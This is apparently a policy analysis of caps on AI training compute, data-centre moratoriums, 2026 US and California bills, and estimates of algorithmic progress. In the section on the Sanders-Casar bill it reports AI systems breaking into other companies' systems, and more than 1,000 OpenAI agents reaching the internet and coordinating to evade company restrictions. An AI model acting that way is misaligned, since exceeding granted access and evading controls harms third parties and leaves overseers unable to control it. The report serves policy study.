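If one H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, it performs about 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule at 40% utilisation. The table applies this figure to the three data centres in Stade's comparison, assuming each uses all its power for one training run on H100s.

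| Power | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW (largest in 2010) | 71,000 | 4 days | 13 months |
| 2 GW (among the largest in 2026) | 1.4 million | 5 hours | 20 days |
| 10 GW (Nvidia's plan) | 7.1 million | 1 hour | 4 days |

Even a law that shrank every data centre to its size in 2010 would allow a developer to pass PauseAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in four days. To keep a developer below that threshold for a full year, the law would have to limit each site to about 1.1 megawatts, which would close many data centres unrelated to AI. The power limit would also allow more computation as chips became more efficient.

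A run cap does just as little for the ecological campaigners. By the same formula, a run at the cap of 10^27 FLOP uses about 1 terawatt-hour of electricity. According to a joint statement published by the privacy group EPIC, the International Energy Agency thought that data centres worldwide could use more than 1,000 times as much in 2026. A company could also use the same data centre for smaller runs or for chatbot requests. The cap might still reduce electricity demand indirectly, since companies build some of the largest clusters to train larger models.

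A moratorium on new data centres has a different weakness, because it leaves existing ones in place. A 2-gigawatt data centre could perform 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, eighteen times the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. Its owner could switch chips from running chatbots to training models, or replace them with better ones, without building anything. A company could also build in another country, or train one model across several sites. The methods that Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss make training across sites easier.

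Supporters of a moratorium can reply that it would work eventually, because larger runs will need larger data centres. If the biggest runs grow four- to fivefold a year from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of late 2025, they will reach 1.8 × 10^28 in about two and a half years, so a moratorium might begin to restrict them in 2028. Better chips and training across several sites would push that date back. A moratorium can also give lawmakers leverage. Bernie Sanders's federal bill would halt new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI, according to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Lawmakers move to halt US data center boom* (2026). Companies that wanted to resume building would have a reason to accept such laws, which could include a limit on training.

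## Bills in the US Congress and California in 2026

None of the main AI bills of 2026 would set a permanent ceiling on training compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest. It would halt work on models that take 10^25 or more operations to train, but only until a new federal department had written rules. The other measures limit construction, the pace of progress or how a lab divides its compute.

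| Measure | What it would limit | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Introduced in March |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Large models temporarily, superintelligence permanently | Introduced in September |
| SAFE AI Act | How fast capabilities may grow | Discussion draft |
| California bill by Josh Becker | Share of a lab's compute that goes into AI improving AI | Introduced on 7 December |

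### A freeze on data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site, whether or not it is used for AI, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. Neighbouring or connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the moratorium by putting up several small buildings side by side.

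If one H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts, 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 of them, which at 40% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. The bill contains no FLOP figure, and its freeze would also cover a large enough liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting.

Building and upgrading would stop on the day the bill became law, even at half-finished sites. The ban on upgrades would prevent owners from filling existing buildings with faster chips, which simpler moratoriums would allow. But the bill doesn't define upgrading, so a court might have to decide whether replacing a broken server with a newer model counts. Like other moratoriums on construction, the freeze would still let existing data centres train large models.

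The freeze would last until Congress had passed laws that

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, deny them subsidies, give local communities a veto and guarantee union jobs.

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Some of the conditions are hard to meet if taken literally, since almost any large building does some harm to the environment. But they would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. Only the product reviews have much to do with dangerous models, and they would take place after training.

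The Secretary of Energy would publish a report every quarter on each data centre's energy, water, emissions, noise and wages. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or what they were used for, so a regulator could work out only a rough upper limit on training compute from the electricity used. The secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and withhold future permits, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms.

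### A pause at 10^25 operations

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, aimed their September bill at the models themselves. They announced it on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* attributes the timing to recent accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents had got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

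The sponsors also say the pause would make the labs keep their promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar promises. Some employees agree that the companies need outside pressure. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters of the bill at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

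The accidents are good evidence that companies don't fully control their present systems, but they don't support any particular compute threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained on 10^25 operations or more. The EU uses the same threshold, and PauseAI used it as one of its tests in 2024. It is a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest training run by late 2025.

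The pause would work much like a run cap while it lasted, with a limit ten times higher than the one in MIRI's draft agreement and a hundred times lower than Aguirre's. It would begin immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before a public release. The 10^25 figure would then be the threshold for licensing, and the department could approve a model of any size that wasn't otherwise illegal.

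The length of the pause therefore depends heavily on the president, who could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty for years. The ceiling would also become less effective during a long pause as algorithms improved.

S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lets the Secretary of Energy write a different definition if Congress approves it, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. The threshold is used only to determine which systems go through a federal evaluation programme.

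Anyone who broke the pause or the permanent bans could face up to 20 years in prison. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). That would matter a good deal for runs planned near the bill's limit. With the 30% error that the European Commission accepts, a run planned at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could end up over the limit, at 1.17 × 10^25. A cautious company would plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24 or build in an automatic stop, so the effective ceiling would be somewhat lower than the one in the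 bill.

### Permanent bans on capabilities

The ban on superintelligence has no FLOP threshold and no end date. The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports that the introduced bill has a narrower definition, which covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Under the summary's definition, a prosecutor could plausibly have argued that the ban covered the best models of 2026 because they already matched people across a broad range of tasks.

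A second, much broader prohibition would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" listed in the bill. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call, others include the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

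Reason's critic, Del Schlangen, objects that this would outlaw models that frontier labs already have. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. Whether that "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but that qualifier doesn't apply to a model that automates the work.

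Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect companies to alter their models instead of deleting them. A company could probably train a model to refuse questions about viruses, but the ability to do AI research would be harder to remove because it depends largely on ordinary programming skills. Schlangen's objection therefore seems right for the leading models, unless the department interprets the list leniently.

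Like the ban on human-level AI in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, the precursor ban would cover dangerous systems trained with little compute, which the pause can't cover. But the precursor ban adds uncertainty to Sanders and Casar's proposal, since someone could follow the compute rule exactly and still end up with an illegal model.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government slow AI without setting a final ceiling. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

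Such a limit needs a measure of capability. If regulators used effective compute, and allowed it to grow by a factor of r each year while algorithms improved by a factor of g, the permitted training compute after t years would be

C × (r / g)^t

where C is the limit at the start. With g at 3, the rate MIRI assumes, an r of 6 would let training runs double in size every year. An r of 3 would keep them the same size, and an r of 2 would make them shrink by a third each year. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling is the case where r is 1. The allowed pace therefore has to be slower than algorithmic progress before it cuts anyone's training compute.

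Regulators could use test scores instead, which are closer to what people care about. Scores usually come too late to prevent a training run, but evaluators inside the company could test the model at intervals during training more easily than an outside agency could.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute used in training runs keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute would rise roughly 40- to 60-fold in that time. A limit on growth that starts afterward would do little about that increase.

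### California's cap on a share of compute

A California bill from State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta would instead cap the share of a lab's compute that goes into recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. The state would review the cap every quarter. The bill followed recommendations from Governor Gavin Newsom's office.

If R is the compute a lab spends on recursive self-improvement, O is all its other compute and s is the permitted share, the rule is

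R / (R + O) ≤ s

which is the same as R ≤ O × s / (1 − s). Suppose, for illustration, that s is 10%. A lab with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, so it could spend 1.3 × 10^26 on recursive self-improvement. A lab with a million chips could spend 1.3 × 10^27. A run cap would treat the two labs alike, whereas the share cap gives the larger one ten times as much.

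A share cap doesn't limit the size of any model. A company could train with 10^28 FLOP if the run didn't count as recursive self-improvement, or if the company did enough other work to keep its share under the cap. But a share cap would reach activities that a run cap ignores, and their compute is what matters if the danger lies in AI research that speeds itself up. For example, a thousand AI agents that design experiments and write training code use inference, and most of their experiments are discarded. Under the European Commission's counting rules, failed experiments don't add to any model's total.

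The second form of the inequality also shows that a lab could get round the cap by increasing its other compute. At a share of 10%, each extra unit of other compute would allow another ninth of a unit for recursive self-improvement. A company could raise its other compute by attracting more chatbot users, renting out chips in its own name or running pointless calculations. The rule would favour companies with many customers. A start-up with no products that used its chips only for AI research would have almost no other compute, so it could do almost no automated research, even if its cluster were tiny.

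To apply any such cap, the state would have to measure the lab's total compute, including chips it rents from cloud companies and chips outside California, and determine the purpose of each job. Invoices and electricity records could give a fair estimate of the total. Purpose is much harder to establish, because a request to fix code runs the same way on a chip whether it comes from a customer's accounting department or from an engineer building the next model. The state would depend on the lab's own labels for its jobs, and on audits to check them.

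The rule would also need a firm definition of recursive self-improvement. If a researcher uses an AI assistant to correct a few lines of training code, the definition would have to cover or exclude both the assistant's compute and the training run that follows. If every run with AI-written code counts, nearly all training at a modern lab is recursive self-improvement, and the rule becomes a cap on training as a share of the business. If only the agents' own inference counts, the lab could stay within a small share and still use everything the agents discover in one enormous run. A middle course would count the agents and their experiments but not the final run, which would need a separate limit.

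The quarterly review is an advantage over the data centre bill and S. 2938, which depend on new decisions by Congress. Suppose a lab doubles its compute every year and algorithms become three times as efficient. To hold the effective compute used for the lab's automated research constant, the state would have to cut the permitted share to a sixth each year, or by about 36% every quarter. An annual review would leave the lab with up to six times the intended amount just before each cut. But the state would have to keep making these cuts against the wishes of some of the richest companies in California.

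### The objection about China

President Trump is the most powerful person who believes that limits on AI would hand the lead to China. Roll Call reported that he told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. He wasn't speaking about Sanders and Casar's bill, but the argument applies to any limit that binds only American companies, because a rival that keeps training while they wait will eventually overtake them.

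The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who supports an AI agency, objects for a related reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. ITIF rejects even a temporary halt to progress. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families.

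The sponsors reply that they don't want the United States to act alone for long. Their bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and would make export controls and coordination with allies part of American policy. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. But Congress can only tell a department to pursue an agreement. It can't make the president conclude one, and in the same UN speech Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

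The bill's order of events is also a problem, because it would impose the pause first and seek international agreement afterwards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei as open to slowing down, but both made this conditional on other countries slowing down too. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory pause on those grounds. He answered that no other industry gets to set its own rules according to how much risk it is willing to take, which is a good argument against voluntary promises but doesn't address the concern about China.

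The moratorium bill addresses foreign rivals more concretely, through export controls. The Commerce Department would have to block shipments of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. This could slow a rival that depends on American hardware, but not one that makes its own chips or already has enough. Allies such as Britain and Japan would probably lose access along with China, because hardly any country combines government approval of AI products with a local veto over data centres and guaranteed union jobs. The controls have no end date and would continue after the moratorium.

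The strength of the objection depends on whether anyone could control superintelligence. Trump assumes that the winner will be able to use it. If Sanders is right that nobody can control it, the first country to build it gains nothing, and the United States would be better off not building it even if China carried on. A ban in one country would not remove the danger from a Chinese system, so it could at best allow time to reach an agreement. A long US lead would help the sponsors' case, because if the United States is as far ahead as Trump says, it could pause for a while without falling behind.

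California is in a weaker position than the federal government because a state can't make treaties or run its own export controls. A lab might also move its automated research to Texas long before Chinese competitors benefited. But a share cap would hurt a company less than a pause, since the company could keep training and selling models and buying chips. The loss in competitiveness would depend almost entirely on the size of the share and what the state counted toward it.

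### Prospects after the elections

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse, so Sanders and his allies would have to reintroduce both of their bills. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but such legislation would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

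The data centre moratorium probably has a worse chance of passing than the superintelligence ban. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in March, and its conditions on unions, subsidies and wealth sharing give Republicans many reasons to vote against it. The superintelligence ban has broader support, including a petition run by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. But even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, called for a more measured approach.

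Casar now seems to prefer a smaller step. In November he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the new Congress and might win Republican votes, as Reason reported. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term only once and doesn't define it. Casar would therefore have to settle the same questions about coding assistants and training runs as Becker. A complete ban makes them harder, because a doubtful case could be a crime instead of just using up part of a lab's allowance, as it would under a share cap.

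The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, which gives it some advantage over the bills from the left, but nobody has formally introduced it. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so it wouldn't override a Californian cap. Becker introduced his bill on the first day of the state legislature's new two-year session and has until 2028 to get it passed. Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor would decide whether to sign or veto it.

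## How the numbers were chosen and whether a cap should fall over time

The run caps in the main proposals since 2023 range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, although most of their supporters fear the same thing.

| Proposal | Run cap | Limit on clusters or chips | Level at which lighter duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's letter (2023) | Nothing "more powerful than GPT-4" | None | None |
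| Yudkowsky (2023) | No figure, but falling over time | No large clusters | None |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | None | 10^21 FLOP |
| PauseAI (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | None | 1 billion parameters |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | None |
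| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | 10^22 FLOP |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | 10^24 FLOP, on their book's website | 8 GPUs without monitoring | 10^22 FLOP |
| Sanders and Casar (2026) | 10^25 operations, until licensing begins | None | 10^25 operations, once licensing begins |

### What the numbers rest on

Most of the caps on a single training run are based on models that already existed. The pause letter named GPT-4, Miotti defended 10^24 FLOP as roughly the compute used to train ChatGPT, and Aguirre put 10^27 FLOP just above anything yet trained. Sanders and Casar use 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as the EU's AI Act. Heim reads that figure as a judgement that models like GPT-4 deserve regulation.

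An existing model is a reasonable basis for a cap set at or below the compute used to train it. People have used GPT-4 for years without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that a cap at its level of compute would be safe, at least with 2023 training methods. There is no such evidence for a cap above the frontier, because nobody has seen what a model trained with that much compute can do.

This kind of anchor becomes outdated as the frontier moves. In 2024 Heim sorted possible thresholds into those above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP), at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) and below it (10^24 to 10^25), and called the lowest range a very cautious choice. By late 2025 the largest run had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in the middle of the highest range. If runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a cap set at twice the compute of the largest run stays above the frontier for about six months.

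MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP rests on a margin for uncertainty instead. Heim suggests one way to size part of such a margin. Regulators could add a buffer of about a factor of ten, because developers may later find better ways to post-train a model of a given size. A cap also needs room for better training algorithms. Suppose a model would become dangerous at D FLOP with today's methods, p is the buffer for post-training, g is the yearly improvement in training algorithms and T is the number of years until the next review. The cap should then be no higher than

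D / (p × g^T)

With p = 10, g = 3 and T = 2, the cap is 90 times lower than D, the amount of compute at which danger begins. Someone who thinks that danger begins at 10^27 FLOP should choose a cap of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody knows D, so the formula can't settle the dispute, but it shows that a cap at the suspected danger point is too high.

MIRI's cap is 1/500 of the compute used in the largest training run of late 2025. If that run was just short of dangerous, reserving a factor of 10 for post-training leaves a factor of 50, which threefold annual progress would use up in about three and a half years. That margin is small for a halt that might have to last for decades.

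The hardware limits are mostly based on how long a run takes or what inspectors can find. MIRI worked out how long a secret run would take on 16 chips, and Aguirre matched his speed limit to several months of computing. Enforcement also limits how low the run caps can be, since small runs are harder to detect than large ones. The highest safe cap could be lower than the lowest enforceable one, in which case no run cap would be enough by itself.

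### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

A cap fixed in FLOP still lets the best permitted model improve as algorithms do. To hold effective compute constant, a cap that starts at C0 has to fall like Yudkowsky's ceiling, to

C(t) = C0 / g^t

after t years. With g = 3, a cap of 10^27 FLOP falls to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. It reaches 10^24 after

ln(1,000) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

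At this rate, a developer at MIRI's cap of 10^24 would need 6.3 years before it could match a model trained today at Aguirre's cap of 10^27. The dispute between the two caps is therefore partly about how long to delay a given capability. If neither cap falls, the lower one delays it by about six years, or by only three if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

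The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model that relates a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the date. The study covers only pre-training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the total gain in efficiency came to about 22,000-fold. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the study's yearly figure runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026).

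Several other estimates are close to threefold. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, from the falling prices of models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps prices near cost. This last estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes the computation needed to run a model, while a run cap limits the computation needed to train one.

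*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the threefold figure with Anthropic's estimate that post-training gives a further threefold improvement each year, for a total of about ninefold. Anthropic called its estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale of capability. Its main method assumes that

capability = k × log10(training compute) + b

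where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family and then calculated b for the other models. If b rises by Δb each year, then

g = 10^(Δb / k)

so a modest error in k makes a large difference. Their central estimate is sixfold a year. If the true value of k were a third lower, the same data would give almost fifteenfold. They also tried a direct method, which looks for models that reached about the same capability with less and less compute. The results ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and the researchers called this method "quite unreliable".

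Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, trusts the direct method more. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025), he used Epoch AI's compute figures and an index that averages ten tests. For each score, he found the smallest training run that had reached it by each date between 2023 and 2025, then fitted a line to the results. The median rate of progress was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expects 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

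As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. That corresponds to at least a 40-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach a given score, though a single pair of models from one company can't establish a general rate.

The table shows what these estimates would do to a cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP.

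| Estimate | Improvement per year | Cap after two years | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as Epoch AI converts their results | 2.2× | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | 10× | 10^25 FLOP | 3 years |
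| Scher's overall expectation | 20× | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.3 years |
| Scher's weighted average | 60× | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's guess of tenfold covers all training, including post-training, and has an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread is noise. Labs often keep their training compute secret, and tests go out of date within a few years, so some of the lines run through only two or three models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that rate would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. The gap probably reflects the inefficiency of Grok 4 more than progress in the field. Scher removed Grok 3 and a large Llama model from his data after a critic objected that they had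 inflated his results. The average fell from about 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

Newer models may also have an unfair advantage on the tests, because developers train them with popular tests in mind and some test questions end up in the training data. Ho thinks this is a reason to lower the estimates only slightly, because the models also get better at other tasks.

A more important difference is between matching an existing model and surpassing it. Scher measured how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. Those developers can use the existing model to generate training data or distil it into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the original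 model.

The right value of g therefore depends on what the cap is for. If governments want to stop anyone from building another copy of an existing dangerous model, they should set g to the catch-up rate, which may be 20-fold or more. If they only want to stop capabilities from rising above today's best, they can use the slower rate at which new methods improve on the frontier. MIRI's draft agreement would leave the old models in use, so small developers could learn from those models and catch up quickly, but would find it much harder to surpass them.

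The gains may also depend on how much compute a developer uses. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP but by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects by training small models with and without various improvements. Most of these each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, whatever the scale. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. In Epoch AI's reading of the results, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

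When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023, they could account for a total 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent progress would then come from using more compute with a few good methods, which a cap would prevent. A low cap also wouldn't have to fall as fast as a high one. The switch to transformers would have justified cutting a cap of 3 × 10^16 FLOP by a factor of 26, but a cap of 10^15 FLOP by a factor of only about six.

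The evidence for this is thin, though it would be good news for supporters of a cap. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for 10^23 are an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, so scale can't easily explain that progress. He thinks better data is the more likely cause, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

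### Who should lower the cap, and how fast

Because these estimates are so uncertain, a fixed rate of decline is risky. Suppose a law lowers the cap tenfold every year. If the true rate of progress is threefold a year, the cap will be 37 times too low after three years. If the true rate is 50-fold, the best permitted run will by then have 125 times as much effective compute as lawmakers intended.

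Some scholars have proposed writing the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts for gains in efficiency much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set a limit of 10^25 FLOP "at 2023 efficiency", for example. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed way to calculate this. The result would depend heavily on which tests were chosen. Heim adds that regulators would need a company's confidential methods, and that they could measure the efficiency of a new method only after training. That takes away much of the advantage of counting compute.

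Keeping the limit in plain FLOP and letting regulators change it is simpler. This works well for reporting thresholds but less well for a cap in an international agreement, because a member that wants a looser cap can block every reduction. A cap that falls automatically at a modest rate, perhaps threefold a year, would put the burden on the member that wants to stop the reductions. Regulators could still lower the cap faster if they found that a small model had matched a much larger one.

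A falling cap would also complicate planning. During a run of nine and a half months, the limit would become about 2.4 times lower if progress were threefold a year, and about six times lower if it were tenfold. The law would have to apply the limit in force on the run's starting date. Developers might then rush to start runs just before each cut, so frequent small cuts would be better than rare large ones.

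Progress could also speed up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that algorithmic progress is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI might automate relatively early. A schedule for lowering the cap based on past progress would then be too slow when it mattered most.

### Why reporting thresholds often rise

People who write about reporting thresholds often want them to go up. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says governments should raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold over time so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. A fixed reporting threshold covers more developers every year. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the paper was written. If regulators had to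 read reports on all of them, they would have less time for the few most likely to be dangerous.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At $1.80 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that many operations cost about $125 million. If a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, the cost falls below $100 million within a year. From then on, any model that met the cost test would also exceed 10^26 operations, and the number of operations needed to reach $100 million would rise by about 30% a year without any action by lawmakers.

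Heim gives reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they only set an upper limit on how fast it needs to fall. If tests show that models of a certain size are harmless, or people get better at defending themselves, regulators can lower it more slowly or even raise it. For instance, defenders might use AI to repair software faster than attackers can use it to break in.

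A rising reporting threshold and a falling cap can both make sense because they have different purposes. Regulators use a reporting threshold to learn about new models, so it should rise as frontier models use more compute. A cap is supposed to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, so it should fall along with the compute needed to reach that capability. Regulators' limited time is reason enough to raise a reporting threshold, even if large models are not becoming safer.

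If one law contained both a falling cap and a reporting threshold, the threshold would probably have to fall too. Once the cap stopped models from growing, the threshold would no longer need to rise to keep up with them. Regulators would be more interested in runs just below the cap, and those runs would get smaller each time the cap fell.

Heim's point about adaptation applies to caps too, but only for some dangers. If society could safely handle twice as much effective compute each year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the cap would need to fall by only a third annually. This kind of adaptation is plausible for cyberattacks or fraud, where defenders learn from experience, but much less plausible for loss of control of a superhuman system, because people might not survive to learn from it.

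### Would a cap slow the research itself?

A cap needs to fall less if it also slows the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute that search requires. Barnett, who works at MIRI, went through the technical reports for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors and listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used. For each one, he estimated the speed of the hardware and, where he could, added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper.

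Some of the most important ideas took very little compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which one H100-equivalent could repeat in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a long training run. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

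Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. A cap at the compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP by Belfield's figure, would have allowed about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. Both are stricter than the limits in MIRI's draft agreement on what anyone may do without approval. Barnett counted the total compute of each research project. A cap on each run would have blocked even less, because a project could spread its compute over many small runs.

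However, the requirements are growing. Among innovations that used non-negligible compute, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at 10^24 FLOP might then start to slow research, although researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it.

The study probably understates how much compute a typical innovation takes. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, secret work at the leading labs and all post-training work. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A developer who can't run the large test won't know which ideas to keep. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for ideas that need less of it.

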